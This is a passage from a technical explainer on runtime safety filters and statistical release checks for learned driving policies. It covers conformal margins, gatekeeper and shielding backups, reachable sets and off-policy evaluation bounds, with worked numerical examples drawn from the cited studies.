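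A prediction error is not necessarily dangerous. Every 500-step drive exceeded the error limit at some point, but in 79% of them the car kept the required gap throughout.

Calibrating on whole drives is one way to handle the dependence. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, set the safety margin from the worst prediction error in each drive. Errors within a drive may then depend on each other in any way, as long as future drives resemble the ones used for calibration. Their experiment did not test this part of the method, because each recorded drive contributed only one four-second plan.

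### Trying again until something passes

Some systems respond to a rejection by proposing another action. Suppose 20 candidate actions are all unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that searches in this way. If its rule-based check rejects every path the driving policy proposes, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks a type of manoeuvre, such as reversing or swerving. The software generates versions of the manoeuvre and checks them, repeating the search until one passes. If the search budget runs out first, the car brakes without a comparable check on the braking.

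The search can free a car that would otherwise stay stuck behind an obstacle. It also gives an unsafe path more opportunities to pass. Similar paths tend to share errors, so the true chance may be well below 64%. But the system runs the highest-scoring path that passes, which favours paths whose danger the check has underestimated.

Chang and Ahmed include path selection in the calibration. Their planner first picks one of 15 candidate paths. Over 150 drives, they compared the chosen path's predicted clearance with the clearance it would have had among the recorded traffic. They ranked the overestimates from smallest to largest and used the 136th as a safety margin. A new path passes only if its predicted clearance is at least as large as this margin. By design, no more than 10% of new drives should contain a path that passes the check and then overlaps another road user.

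With a single predicted future, the margin was 1.43 metres and 69% of paths passed. Averaging the worst tenth of many predicted futures reduced the margin to 0.03 metres, and 87% passed. In 150 test drives, the first version passed 103 paths, of which one led to an overlap, and the second passed 131, of which three did. These are too few overlaps to rank the two versions. The 10% limit applies to all drives, including those whose paths fail the check.

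Trying several thresholds creates the same selection problem. If ten thresholds all have a true collision rate of 2% and each is tested in its own 250 episodes, the average result is 5 collisions, but there is a 73% chance that at least one threshold will show 2 or fewer. Reporting that threshold's result as its collision rate would make the system look more than twice as safe as it is. Hart and Knoll also picked the best of the thresholds they tested and reported its result from the same episodes. They chose zero, which is the strictest possible threshold and an obvious one to try, so the bias is probably small.

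Zhong and colleagues report a collision miss rate of 9.7% on the data used to set the threshold and 14% on separate data. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable because of this reuse of data. The first figure also comes from a single training run and the second is an average of three, so the reuse may not account for the whole gap.

*AutoAgent0* tests six thresholds on the same 34 simulated routes. Its check gives safer paths a higher score, so a higher threshold is stricter. The table converts the published rates to counts.

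| Threshold | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful routes | Control steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1.8% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 | 0.7% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 1.1% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 | 4.2% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 | 8.6% |

The most routes succeed at the default threshold of 0.43. Another reason to use it is that it rejects any path that fails two of the three softer criteria (time to collision, progress and lane keeping). But raising the threshold slightly to 0.45 increases collisions from 2 to 5, which is hard to explain except by chance. At the strictest threshold there are no collisions, but more than a third of routes time out. By the rule of three, the true collision rate at that threshold could still be almost 9%.

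A safer procedure is to choose the threshold on one set of data with a built-in correction. *CORA* (2026), a paper about software agents that operate phone apps, picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{harmful actions accepted} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of harmful actions. With 250 cases and $\alpha$ at 1%, the threshold may let through at most one harmful action. The expected rate on new cases then stays below 1%, provided that they come from the same population. In driving, that condition is difficult to meet, because a new threshold changes the situations that the car gets into later. Zhou and colleagues note that changing their filter's margin changes the drives themselves and therefore calls for fresh calibration.

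### Thresholds that adapt to traffic

A margin that works on an empty road may be too small in a traffic jam. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the car a risk budget $B$ for a drive of $T$ steps and recalculates the threshold at every step:

$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\, g_t.$$

$C_t$ is the risk already taken, and $g_t$ is a factor of at most 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1 in light traffic. If the car has used 8 units by halfway, the threshold drops to 0.04, or to 0.02 if dense traffic halves it. If the car has used only 1 unit, the threshold rises to 0.18. A low-risk first half therefore allows riskier driving in the second, which is hard to justify when the risk is a collision.

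Across four simulated driving tasks, adding the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. In the merging task with the most changeable traffic, the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The experiment compared the filtered policy only with the same policy unfiltered, so it does not show that an adaptive threshold works better than a fixed one. Tomashevskiy also assumes that an acceptable fallback action always exists and does not tabulate how often the system used one.

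Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, did compare an adaptive threshold with a fixed one. Their filter estimates how safe the next action is and subtracts a margin based on its past errors. If the result is too low, a backup policy takes over. The margin comes from a setting $\alpha_t$ that changes after every step,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t),$$

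where $e_t$ is 1 if the last estimate was too optimistic by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger margin. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, each such error lowers the setting by 0.04 and each acceptable estimate raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one estimate in five is wrong.

In a simple simulated car with unpredictable speed and steering, unsafe steps fell from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600, while steps under the backup policy rose from 18 to 26. In a harder navigation task, the strictest adaptive setting cut unsafe steps from 140 to 20 in 1,000, and backup steps rose from 435 to 463. Under that setting, the car reached 0.8 goals per run, compared with 1.2 under the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter. These counts of unsafe steps are based on the filter's own learned estimate, not actual collisions. The mathematical guarantee covers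 only the long-run average, so errors could still be concentrated in the most dangerous moments.

Some of the measured benefit of an adaptive margin may come from comparing it with a badly chosen fixed one. In the main test by Zhou and colleagues, an adaptive margin kept the required gap in 94.3% of drives and a fixed one in 88.9%. After they tuned the fixed margin on separate drives, it succeeded in 162 of 180 new drives and the adaptive margin in 158, a difference that could easily be chance. Another filter did better than both, with 171. Instead of using a learned margin, it tested each command against eight models of the car with different masses, road slopes and responses to the controls.

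### Reporting fallbacks beside collisions

A car can have a low collision rate because it hardly moves. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should publish the fallback frequency alongside the collision rate, and they do so for 600 simulated robot episodes per configuration. Random choice among candidate actions, with a safety check, led to collisions in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a learned ranking without the check. But random choice completed only 31% of tasks, compared with 59% for the ranking, and its fallback frequency was 12%. The ranking and the check together led to collisions in 3% of episodes and completed 62% of tasks, with a fallback frequency of 8%.

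*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar figures for driving, listing fallbacks alongside mission results. A monitor that checked only the current state averaged 30 fallbacks, while one that predicted immediate driving dangers averaged fewer than 3.

A fallback frequency needs a unit, because the same fallback can seem rare when counted by time step and routine when counted by drive. In one set of 180 drives by Zhou and colleagues, the adaptive filter used emergency braking in 1.4% of time steps but in 145 drives (81%). The 76% execution rate from 2020 is also ambiguous without a unit.

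The frequency gives only $P(\text{reject})$, so developers also need to publish what happens under the fallback. Zhou and colleagues also recorded that the gap to the car ahead was shorter than required in 276 of the 1,241 emergency-braking steps, though none involved a collision.

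## Requiring a verified backup plan

A sample of simulated worlds, like Hart and Knoll's twelve, can miss the behaviour that causes a crash. Engineers can instead choose physical limits for another vehicle, such as its hardest braking and strongest acceleration, and have software calculate every position those limits allow. These positions make up the vehicle's *reachable set*.

Suppose the van behind the gap is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and can accelerate at 3. Over the next two seconds it will travel between 6.25 metres, if it brakes to a stop, and 26 metres, if it accelerates as hard as it can. The three accelerations in the 2020 experiment would have put it at 16, 20 or 24 metres. A merging car that stays clear of the whole range is safe from the van whether the van's driver brakes hard, speeds up, or does both in turn.

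Reachable sets also handle combinations of behaviours with little computation. The software computes one set per vehicle, so four neighbours need only four sets, and a path that avoids all of them is safe however the neighbours combine their behaviours. This covers the squeeze between an accelerating van and a braking car ahead, which the 12 worlds missed.

The drawback is that the sets soon fill the road. After four seconds the van's range runs from 6.25 to 64 metres, and hardly any merge could avoid all of it. Most designs therefore let the policy act only if a safe *backup* will still exist afterwards, rather than requiring its whole plan to be safe against everything. A backup is a fallback manoeuvre that the software has verified, such as braking to a stop in the car's own lane.

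### The gatekeeper algorithm

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, proposed a design of this kind for robots in changing surroundings. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, give the theory in full. At each check, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. A planner proposes a nominal trajectory for the next $T_H$ seconds. A reinforcement-learning policy chooses only one action at a time, so the software has to simulate it forward to get a trajectory.
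2. The software picks a switching time $t_s$, keeps the nominal trajectory up to that moment and appends a backup. Within $T_B$ seconds the backup must reach a *backup set*, a group of safe states that a known controller can stay in forever.
3. The software checks that the joined trajectory stays in the safe region from now until $t_s + T_B$.
4. It repeats this for other switching times and commits to the valid trajectory with the latest switch.
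5. If no candidate is valid, the vehicle continues on the trajectory it committed to earlier, which already ends in a backup.

For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second with 50 metres of clear road visible ahead needs 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it drives on for 1.8 seconds and then brakes, it stops after 49.5 metres, so the trajectory is valid. If it waits 2 seconds, it needs 52.5 metres, so the trajectory is invalid. With switching times 0.2 seconds apart, the car commits to braking after 1.8 seconds.

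The car will probably never switch to its backup plan. At the next check, 0.2 seconds later, it has moved 3 metres and on an open road can see 3 metres further, so the latest valid time to switch is again 1.8 seconds away. If fog stops the view from extending, that time gets closer with each check until the car brakes.

The original rule was to choose the latest valid switch. The 2025 version also lets engineers use other criteria, such as the smallest deviation from the nominal plan. Either way, the software searches over a single number, which keeps the check fast. Agrawal and Panagou tested Gatekeeper on a simulated formation flight through 24 forbidden zones. It needed 3.6 seconds of computing for the whole flight and never entered a zone. A general-purpose optimiser, which recalculated the full trajectory at every update, needed 303 seconds and entered some of the zones.

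### Why a few seconds are enough

Agrawal and Panagou prove that a valid trajectory is safe at all later times, even though the software checks only a few seconds of it. The vehicle reaches the backup set by $t_s + T_B$, and the backup controller keeps it there. Every state in the set is safe, so the software doesn't need to check the trajectory beyond that time.

The rest is an induction over the checks. Suppose that when a check begins, the vehicle is following a trajectory that is safe forever. If a new candidate passes, the vehicle moves to another trajectory that is safe forever. If none passes, it keeps the old one. In both cases, the vehicle is following a trajectory that is safe forever when the next check begins.

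The argument rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail during a merge |
|---|---|
| The car starts with a safe trajectory | The gate takes over when the car is already too close to the van to brake in time |
| The model of the car's dynamics is correct | The road is icy, and the car needs far more distance to stop |
| The reachable sets contain all real behaviour | The van brakes harder than its assumed limit, or the sensors miss a motorcycle |
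| The backup works | The car stops safely on the slip road, and a lorry hits it from behind |

If all four conditions hold, the chance of a crash is zero whether the learned policy or the backup is driving, no matter how good the policy is. The remaining risk is that one of the conditions is false.

Such a gate has no risk threshold, but engineers can make it stricter or looser by changing the limits that define the reachable sets. If they assume that vans can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gate will make fewer false acceptances and more false rejections.

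Proofs usually cover only some of the assumptions. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) separates sensing and predicting the surroundings correctly from responding correctly to those predictions, and its guarantee addresses the response. The 2025 gatekeeper proof leaves out disturbances such as wind, which the original version handles.

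### Model predictive shielding

*Model predictive shielding* is similar to gatekeeper but simpler, since it tries only one switching time. The software checks whether the vehicle could follow the policy for one control step and then carry out the backup. If so, the policy drives for that step; otherwise, the backup starts immediately. Shielding suits learned policies because it needs only the policy's next action.

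*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. If gatekeeper searches at least one control step ahead, it accepts the policy in every state where shielding does. It also accepts the policy in some states where shielding rejects it, because a backup may be impossible one step from now but possible again two seconds later.

One of their simulations shows the difference on a motorway. The car's own lane is clear. The backup plan is to change to an empty lane further across, but another car is moving along the lane in between. Shielding carries out the lane change, although driving on would have been safe. Gatekeeper finds a later moment when the lane change would work and keeps the car going straight ahead. Over five trials with the same obstacle layout, the ordinary controller drove the car 100% of the time with gatekeeper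 and 67.5% with shielding.

In one simulation, a robot was in a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through, faster than the robot could move. The robot could only avoid it by sheltering in a pocket in the wall. With shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, whereas with gatekeeper it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then went on to finish its task.

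The filter tests the policy by whether an escape is possible, even when the policy's own path is safe. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". Gatekeeper reduces it only as far as it can predict traffic. Its motorway search covered six seconds. If the software has only the van's speed of 10 metres per second and its limits of 8 metres per second squared for braking and 3 for acceleration, the van's possible positions after six seconds span more than 100 metres. Few long trajectories in dense traffic would pass a check against that whole range, and with a short search gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like shielding.

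### A lane-changing agent from 2020

In the same year as Hart and Knoll's experiment, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff combined reachable sets with reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. They trained agents that could move left, move right or carry on. Before each choice, a safety layer planned a trajectory for every option, ending in hard braking, and compared it with the reachable sets of nearby vehicles. It then removed the unsafe options. If no safe option was left, a verified cruise control took over and kept a safe distance from the car in front.

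The test traffic came from recordings of German motorways. In each scenario, the researchers replaced one recorded vehicle with the agent. The agent's goal was to reach the spot where the real driver had ended up about 12 seconds later. They tested two kinds of neural network, one of which (the LSTM) has a memory for earlier observations.

| Agent | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
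| LSTM with safety layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Simple network without safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Simple network with safety layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The collision figures leave out crashes that the agent did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind. Recorded cars cannot react to the agent, so some of those crashes would not happen in real traffic. But excluding them also means the test could not show whether the agent's caution leads to rear-end collisions.

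The layer avoided a collision in about 1% of scenarios but reduced the share of goals reached by 7.5 to 21.7 percentage points. Part of that loss came from training, not from the layer itself. Agents trained without the layer and given it only for the test reached 87% of goals without causing a collision. With the layer, the agents' average speed was almost the same as that of the human drivers.

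Agents that had always trained behind the layer came to depend on it. They had never experienced a dangerous situation and had not learned to avoid one. When the researchers removed the layer, these agents collided in 23% to 27% of scenarios, compared with about 1% for agents that had trained without it. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the approach to city driving, including intersections, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*.

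### Connected vehicles on an unfamiliar map

A backup requirement is meant to keep a policy safe even on roads it didn't train on, where it may drive much worse. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, with 16 and 12 vehicles respectively. Every vehicle ran the same learned policy and broadcast its position and route to the others.

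The researchers trained 30 policies, half on each of two maps, with three different reward functions. Every policy collided on the map it had not trained on. The ten policies trained with the best reward function averaged 0.05 collisions per kilometre on their training map and 0.59 on the other. The averages for the other two groups rose from 0.71 to 1.61 and from 0.86 to 1.27.

Their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle took its next action and then braked as hard as possible along its own route. Once all the vehicles have stopped, they stay stopped, so the filter needs no separately constructed backup set. If the predicted clearances are too small, the filter looks for the acceptable command closest to the policy's own. It applies the full backup only if that search fails.

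To make the test hard, Xu and colleagues used ten policies from early in training, when the policies still drove fast and collided often. They ran each policy three times on both maps, for one minute per run.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Steps under full backup | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Best filter that looks only one step ahead | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
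| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 6.6% | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 0.3% | 1.20 |

A filter that looks only one step ahead fails because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. It does not brake while the gap to a stationary car is large, and by the time it does, the gap may be shorter than the stopping distance. Shielding avoids this problem and prevented every collision, but it used full braking about 20 times as often as the new filter. The extra braking barely affected traffic flow, so the main benefit of the new filter over shielding is probably a smoother ride.

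The absence of collisions is weak evidence about real roads. The 60 runs add up to 14 vehicle-hours, or at most 700 kilometres at the 50 km/h speed limit. More importantly, the simulator moved the vehicles with the same equations that the filter used to predict them, so the assumption of correct dynamics was guaranteed to hold. The proof already implied the result, and the experiment mainly confirmed that the software worked and measured its drawbacks. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller runs, 0.1 seconds apart. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between them, while the filter guarantees a clearance of only 10 centimetres between vehicles.

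Collision counts also do not always reveal a broken guarantee. Another backup-based filter in the comparison had no collisions either, but in 14 of its 60 runs the vehicles reached a state from which the backup no longer kept the required clearance.

The filter can also help improve the policy. Xu and colleagues continued training the ten early policies with the filter switched on and a penalty for each correction it made. None of them collided during this training. Afterwards, with the filter off, their collision rate was 0.04 per kilometre, down from 0.89. Krasowski and colleagues' agents, by contrast, drove worse without their layer. The penalty is a likely reason for the difference, since Xu and colleagues' policies learned from it which actions the filter would reject.

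In a final test, filtered policies replaced all 1,264 drivers in recordings from the roundabout. They covered 115 kilometres without a collision and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly by entering the roundabout through smaller gaps. Human drivers were more likely to enter than wait if the next circulating car was at least 3.9 seconds away. For the policies, this threshold was 1.4 seconds. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it sometimes let a car enter in front of another that then had to brake.

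Human drivers could not safely copy this behaviour, because they do not know where the other cars are going. The guarantee requires every vehicle to run the filter and broadcast its state and route without delay. This agreement among the vehicles replaces the assumption about how other vehicles will behave. The study included no pedestrians or cyclists, and one ordinary driver in the roundabout would invalidate the proof.

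### Black ice

A backup that engineers have verified on a dry road may not work on ice. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a car travelling at 10 metres per second on a three-lane road with one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice. Friction was 0.25 on the ice and 1.0 elsewhere, and the car had no information about the change until it reached the patch. Stopping from that speed takes at least 20 metres on the ice, compared with at least 5 metres on the rest of the road.

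The backups were braking, changing to the left lane and changing to the right lane. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that these backups worked under the original conditions. The table shows how often each method failed in 100 trials when it had only one backup. A failure is a collision or a moment when the filter could find no acceptable command.

| Method | Braking | Left lane change | Right lane change |
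|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Gatekeeper | 78% | 76% | 82% |
| Command adjustment, backup must reach a backup set | 62% | 34% | 35% |
| Command adjustment, backup checked for 3 seconds | 78% | 30% | 14% |

Gatekeeper did no better than shielding. It keeps to the last committed trajectory, which is safe only while that trajectory remains valid. On the ice, the plan to brake before the obstacle was no longer valid because it assumed more grip than the road had.

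Kim and colleagues' own method used four policies: the three backups and the ordinary controller. At every step, it simulated each policy for three seconds with the latest friction estimate and discarded those that led to a collision. It then chose the remaining policy that left the widest range of permissible commands, and changed the ordinary controller's command only as much as needed to bring it within that range. The method did not fail in any of the 100 trials, though by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

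Having several backups did not prevent failures by itself. A variant with the same library of backups chose whichever one required the smallest immediate change to the command, and it failed in 34% of trials. An older method with several backups also had no failures, but it took an average of 494 milliseconds per step, while the new method took 6. The car's controller updated every 50 milliseconds, so the older method was too slow to keep up.

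The library method gains this flexibility but loses the induction. A three-second simulation shows that a policy is safe for that long, but doesn't show that another safe policy will exist afterwards. If no policy in the library passes, the car uses the least bad one without a guarantee. This happens in harder settings. When Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hospital robot, it collided or found no acceptable command in 12% of cases, compared with 86% or more for the alternatives. The ordinary controller in the ice experiment was also not a learned policy, although the filters would treat a learned policy the same way.

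Engineers could keep the permanent guarantee by assuming that every road is icy, but this would slow the car on dry roads too. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a given distance is proportional to the square root of friction, so assuming a quarter of the friction halves the permitted speed.

### Hidden road users and excessive caution

The same trade-off arises when the car's view is too limited. Between October 2023 and April 2024, Waymo reported three collisions in which a bus, a lorry or an SUV had hidden the other road user. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite these collisions and extend reachable sets to possible hidden vehicles. The software assumes that any area out of view could contain a vehicle and calculates where that vehicle could go.

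They simulated a car with a target speed of 15 metres per second approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. With 15 metres of view, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car must travel at no more than about 11 metres per second to stop for a stationary vehicle just out of sight.

Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners. The first ignored hidden vehicles and could not stop in time when a stationary car appeared. The second had a safety filter that accounted for hidden vehicles, but it did not include the filter's backup requirement in its planning. It drove on for two seconds, braked hard whether or not a car was there, and sped up again if the road was empty. The third included the requirement in its planning and slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene. Much of the discomfort of a backup check may therefore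 come from adding it to a planner that doesn't account for it. The simulation had a single lane and perfect sensing of everything in view, so it does not show how the method would perform at a busy junction.

Hart objected that worst-case checks can leave a car very little room to move. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent drives more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic. The roundabout study suggests that requiring a backup plan is not the main cause of this caution, since its vehicles had to keep one available and still drove faster than people. They could do this because they had much more information about what the other vehicles would do.

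Software can infer some of that information without communication. If the car's sensors showed a second ago that a stretch of road was empty, the only vehicles that can be there now are those that were close enough to arrive since then. This makes the reachable set smaller without weakening the guarantee.

Traffic rules can narrow the sets much further. Krasowski and colleagues assume, for example, that nobody reverses on a motorway. Suppose a parked lorry hides everything on a side road more than 20 metres from the junction, and the car needs 2 seconds to cross. If everyone on the side road obeys a 30 km/h limit, a hidden vehicle can travel at most 17 metres in that time, so the car may go. But a driver doing 50 km/h would travel 28 metres and could hit the car.

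With such rules, the guarantee covers only collisions with people who obey them. It then means that the car will not be at fault, which is less useful to an injured passenger than a guarantee of no collision. It could be least useful to the people who most need protection. For example, a rule that pedestrians do not run into the road from behind parked cars would have excluded from the guarantee the child whom Waymo's car hit in Santa Monica.

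Engineers can test their limits and rules against recordings of real traffic, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend for the physical limits. If a single van leaves its calculated set, that proves the set was too small. If no van does so in 10,000 independent recordings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, using the rule of three at 95% confidence.

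## Statistical bounds from recorded driving

A release check can use off-policy evaluation instead of a simulator if the old policy has driven a great deal. Engineers estimate the new policy's score from the old policy's logs, then subtract a margin for statistical error. They deploy the new policy only if the result, a *lower confidence bound*, exceeds the old policy's score.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, call this problem high-confidence off-policy evaluation. The task is to find a bound $V_\delta$ for which

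$$P\big(V_\delta \le V(\pi_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

without ever running the new policy. $V$ is the policy's average score and $\delta$ is the error rate that the engineers accept. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the bound may be too high for at most one data set in twenty. Because the score is an average over all the logged traffic, a new policy can pass while driving worse in the rain, as long as it drives sufficiently better on dry roads.

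### Reweighting the old drives

Suppose that when a van is close behind the gap, the old policy chooses at random, merging 20% of the time and waiting 80%. The new policy would merge 60% of the time. The logs contain 1,000 such encounters. The car merged in 200 of them and crashed in 10 of those merges. It did not crash in any of the 800 encounters where it waited.

The new policy would merge three times as often and wait half as often, so each logged merge counts three times and each logged wait counts half. The estimated crash rate is $10 \times 3 / 1{,}000$, or 3%, as expected for a policy that merges 60% of the time and crashes in 5% of its merges.

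This method is *importance sampling*. In a drive with $H$ decisions, the weight is a product of ratios:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of logged drive $i$, which could be its total reward or simply 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Importance sampling weights each recorded drive by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that recorded it. Each of these is the probability of the policy's choices multiplied by the probability of the traffic's responses, such as those of a van driver. The second factor is the same under both policies, so it cancels, and the method needs no simulator. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the estimate is unbiased,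 meaning that it is correct on average over many data sets.

The old policy must have had some chance of doing everything that the new one might do, a condition known as *coverage*. If the old policy never merged ahead of a close van, the logs would contain 1,000 waits with a weight of 0.4 each, and the estimated crash rate would be zero. The weights should average about 1, so an average well below 1 suggests that coverage has failed. But if only one encounter in 500 involves a close van and the policies agree everywhere else, the average is 0.9988, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

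Coverage is a serious obstacle for driving. A conventional planner picks the same manoeuvre every time it meets the same scene, so its logs contain no evidence about any other choice. To collect that evidence, engineers would have to make the planner try alternatives at random in real traffic. Trying the risky merge only 1% of the time would endanger few people, but each logged merge would have a weight of 60.

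Engineers also have to keep the test data separate from the training data. Jiang and Li point out that the estimate is no longer unbiased if the new policy depends on the drives used to evaluate it. For example, suppose two manoeuvres each lead to a crash 5% of the time, and the logs contain 20 attempts at each. Each manoeuvre has a 36% chance of having no recorded crashes. Training will favour a manoeuvre with no recorded crashes, and an estimate from the same 20 attempts will then give it a crash rate of zero, while fresh logs would give about 5%. Setting data aside solves the problem only for the first test, because engineers who revise the policy after every failed test gradually fit it to the test data too.

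### Fifty decisions in a row

In the 2020 merging experiment, each step lasted 0.2 seconds, so a ten-second merge takes 50 decisions. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make each logged choice, the merge's weight is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.000014. If one of 10,000 logged drives had a weight of 9,100 and ended in a crash, that drive alone would add 91 percentage points to the estimated crash rate.

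Such extreme weights are rare, so suppose instead that each ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. The weights then average exactly 1, and the average squared weight is $1.04^H$. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of drives by the average squared weight gives the equivalent number of unweighted drives. For 50 decisions the divisor is 7.1, so 10,000 logged merges are about as informative as 1,400 unweighted ones. For 500 decisions, or 100 seconds of driving, the divisor is about 330 million. The method can therefore work for a single merge but be useless for a trip across town, even though the two policies differ by only 20% at each step.

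A guaranteed bound needs a lot of data even without weights. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard result for averages of independent values that lie within a known range $b$. To keep an estimate from being wrong in one direction by more than $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$n \ge \frac{b^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. For a crash rate, $b$ is 1. Bounding it to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million episodes. If weights can reach 9,100, so can $b$, and the requirement grows 83 million times.

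Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events because it allows for outcomes as variable as a coin toss. Under the rule of three, only 3,000 crash-free episodes are needed to put the upper limit on the crash rate at 0.1%. But the rule assumes that every episode counts equally, so it does not apply to weighted drives.

The weights also skew the errors. When a few heavily weighted drives account for much of the true average, most samples miss them and the estimate comes out too low. This error is cautious if the score is the success rate, but if the score is the crash rate, the new policy will usually look safer than it is.

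Two simple changes to the formula reduce the variance. The first multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later decisions could not have affected it. This helps with rewards early in the drive, but the reward for a crash after 500 decisions is still multiplied by 500 ratios. The second divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of drives. With a single logged drive, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the old policy's result. Hanna and colleagues explain that the estimate moves from the old policy's value towards the new one's as data accumulate, so with few drives it tends to make the two policies look alike.

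### What the remedies give up

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with a model's prediction and corrects it using the logs. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of merges ahead of the van end in a crash, which alone would put the new policy's crash rate at 2.4%. The 200 logged merges led to 10 crashes, two more than the model predicted. Each extra crash counts three times, which adds 0.6 percentage points and brings the estimate back to 3%.

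For longer drives, Jiang and Li apply the correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

$$V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

$\hat V$ is the model's prediction for the situation, $\hat Q$ is its prediction once the action is known, and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for that step. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as engineers fit the model to separate data. In benchmark tests, the lower variance let a learning system accept good policies more readily without accepting more bad ones.

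The correction helps much less with rare crashes. As Jiang and Li acknowledge, it removes only the variance from the old policy's random choices, not the variance from unpredictable outcomes. In the merge example, even a model with the true 5% crash rate would reduce the variance by only 4%, because nobody can predict which merges will end in a crash. A doubly robust estimate would be far more useful for comparing travel times.

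A second remedy is to rely on the model entirely. Hanna and colleagues combine this with *bootstrapping*, which measures how much an estimate depends on the particular drives in the log:

1. Draw as many drives from the log as it contains, allowing repeats.
2. Fit a model of how traffic responds to those drives.
3. Run the new policy in the model and record its average score.
4. Repeat many times, sort the scores, and take the one 5% of the way up as the lower bound.

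On two test tasks, this method needed far less data than importance sampling did. But it again relies on a simulator, this time one learned from the logs. Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of bias. The model's predictions are guesses wherever the log contains no data, and the model may be of a type that cannot represent real traffic however much data it gets. Bootstrapping does not reveal the second problem. If no version of the model allows vans to change lanes, all the versions will give similar results, and the bound will be narrow and wrong. Hanna and colleagues also derive a limit on the bias, but in practice it is too loose to subtract from the bound.

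Bootstrapping can also produce an approximate bound directly from the weighted drives. According to Hanna and colleagues, Philip Thomas and others had shown that this needs about a tenth as much data as the guaranteed bounds. Hanna's group calls the bound "semi-safe" because it approximates the chosen error rate but doesn't guarantee it for any finite number of drives. They consider it accurate in practice and note its use in high-risk medical predictions.

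The bootstrap works poorly for crash rates. If 250 logged drives contain no crash, every resample also contains none, so the bootstrap gives an upper limit of zero on the crash rate. The rule of three gives 1.2%. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable when there are no recorded crashes, which is when a company would most want to use it.

The remaining remedy is for companies that keep checking as logs come in. If they recalculate an ordinary bound every night and release the policy the first time it passes, a bad policy gets many chances. They can avoid this by dividing the accepted error among the checks, for instance by allowing the $k$-th check an error rate of

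$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

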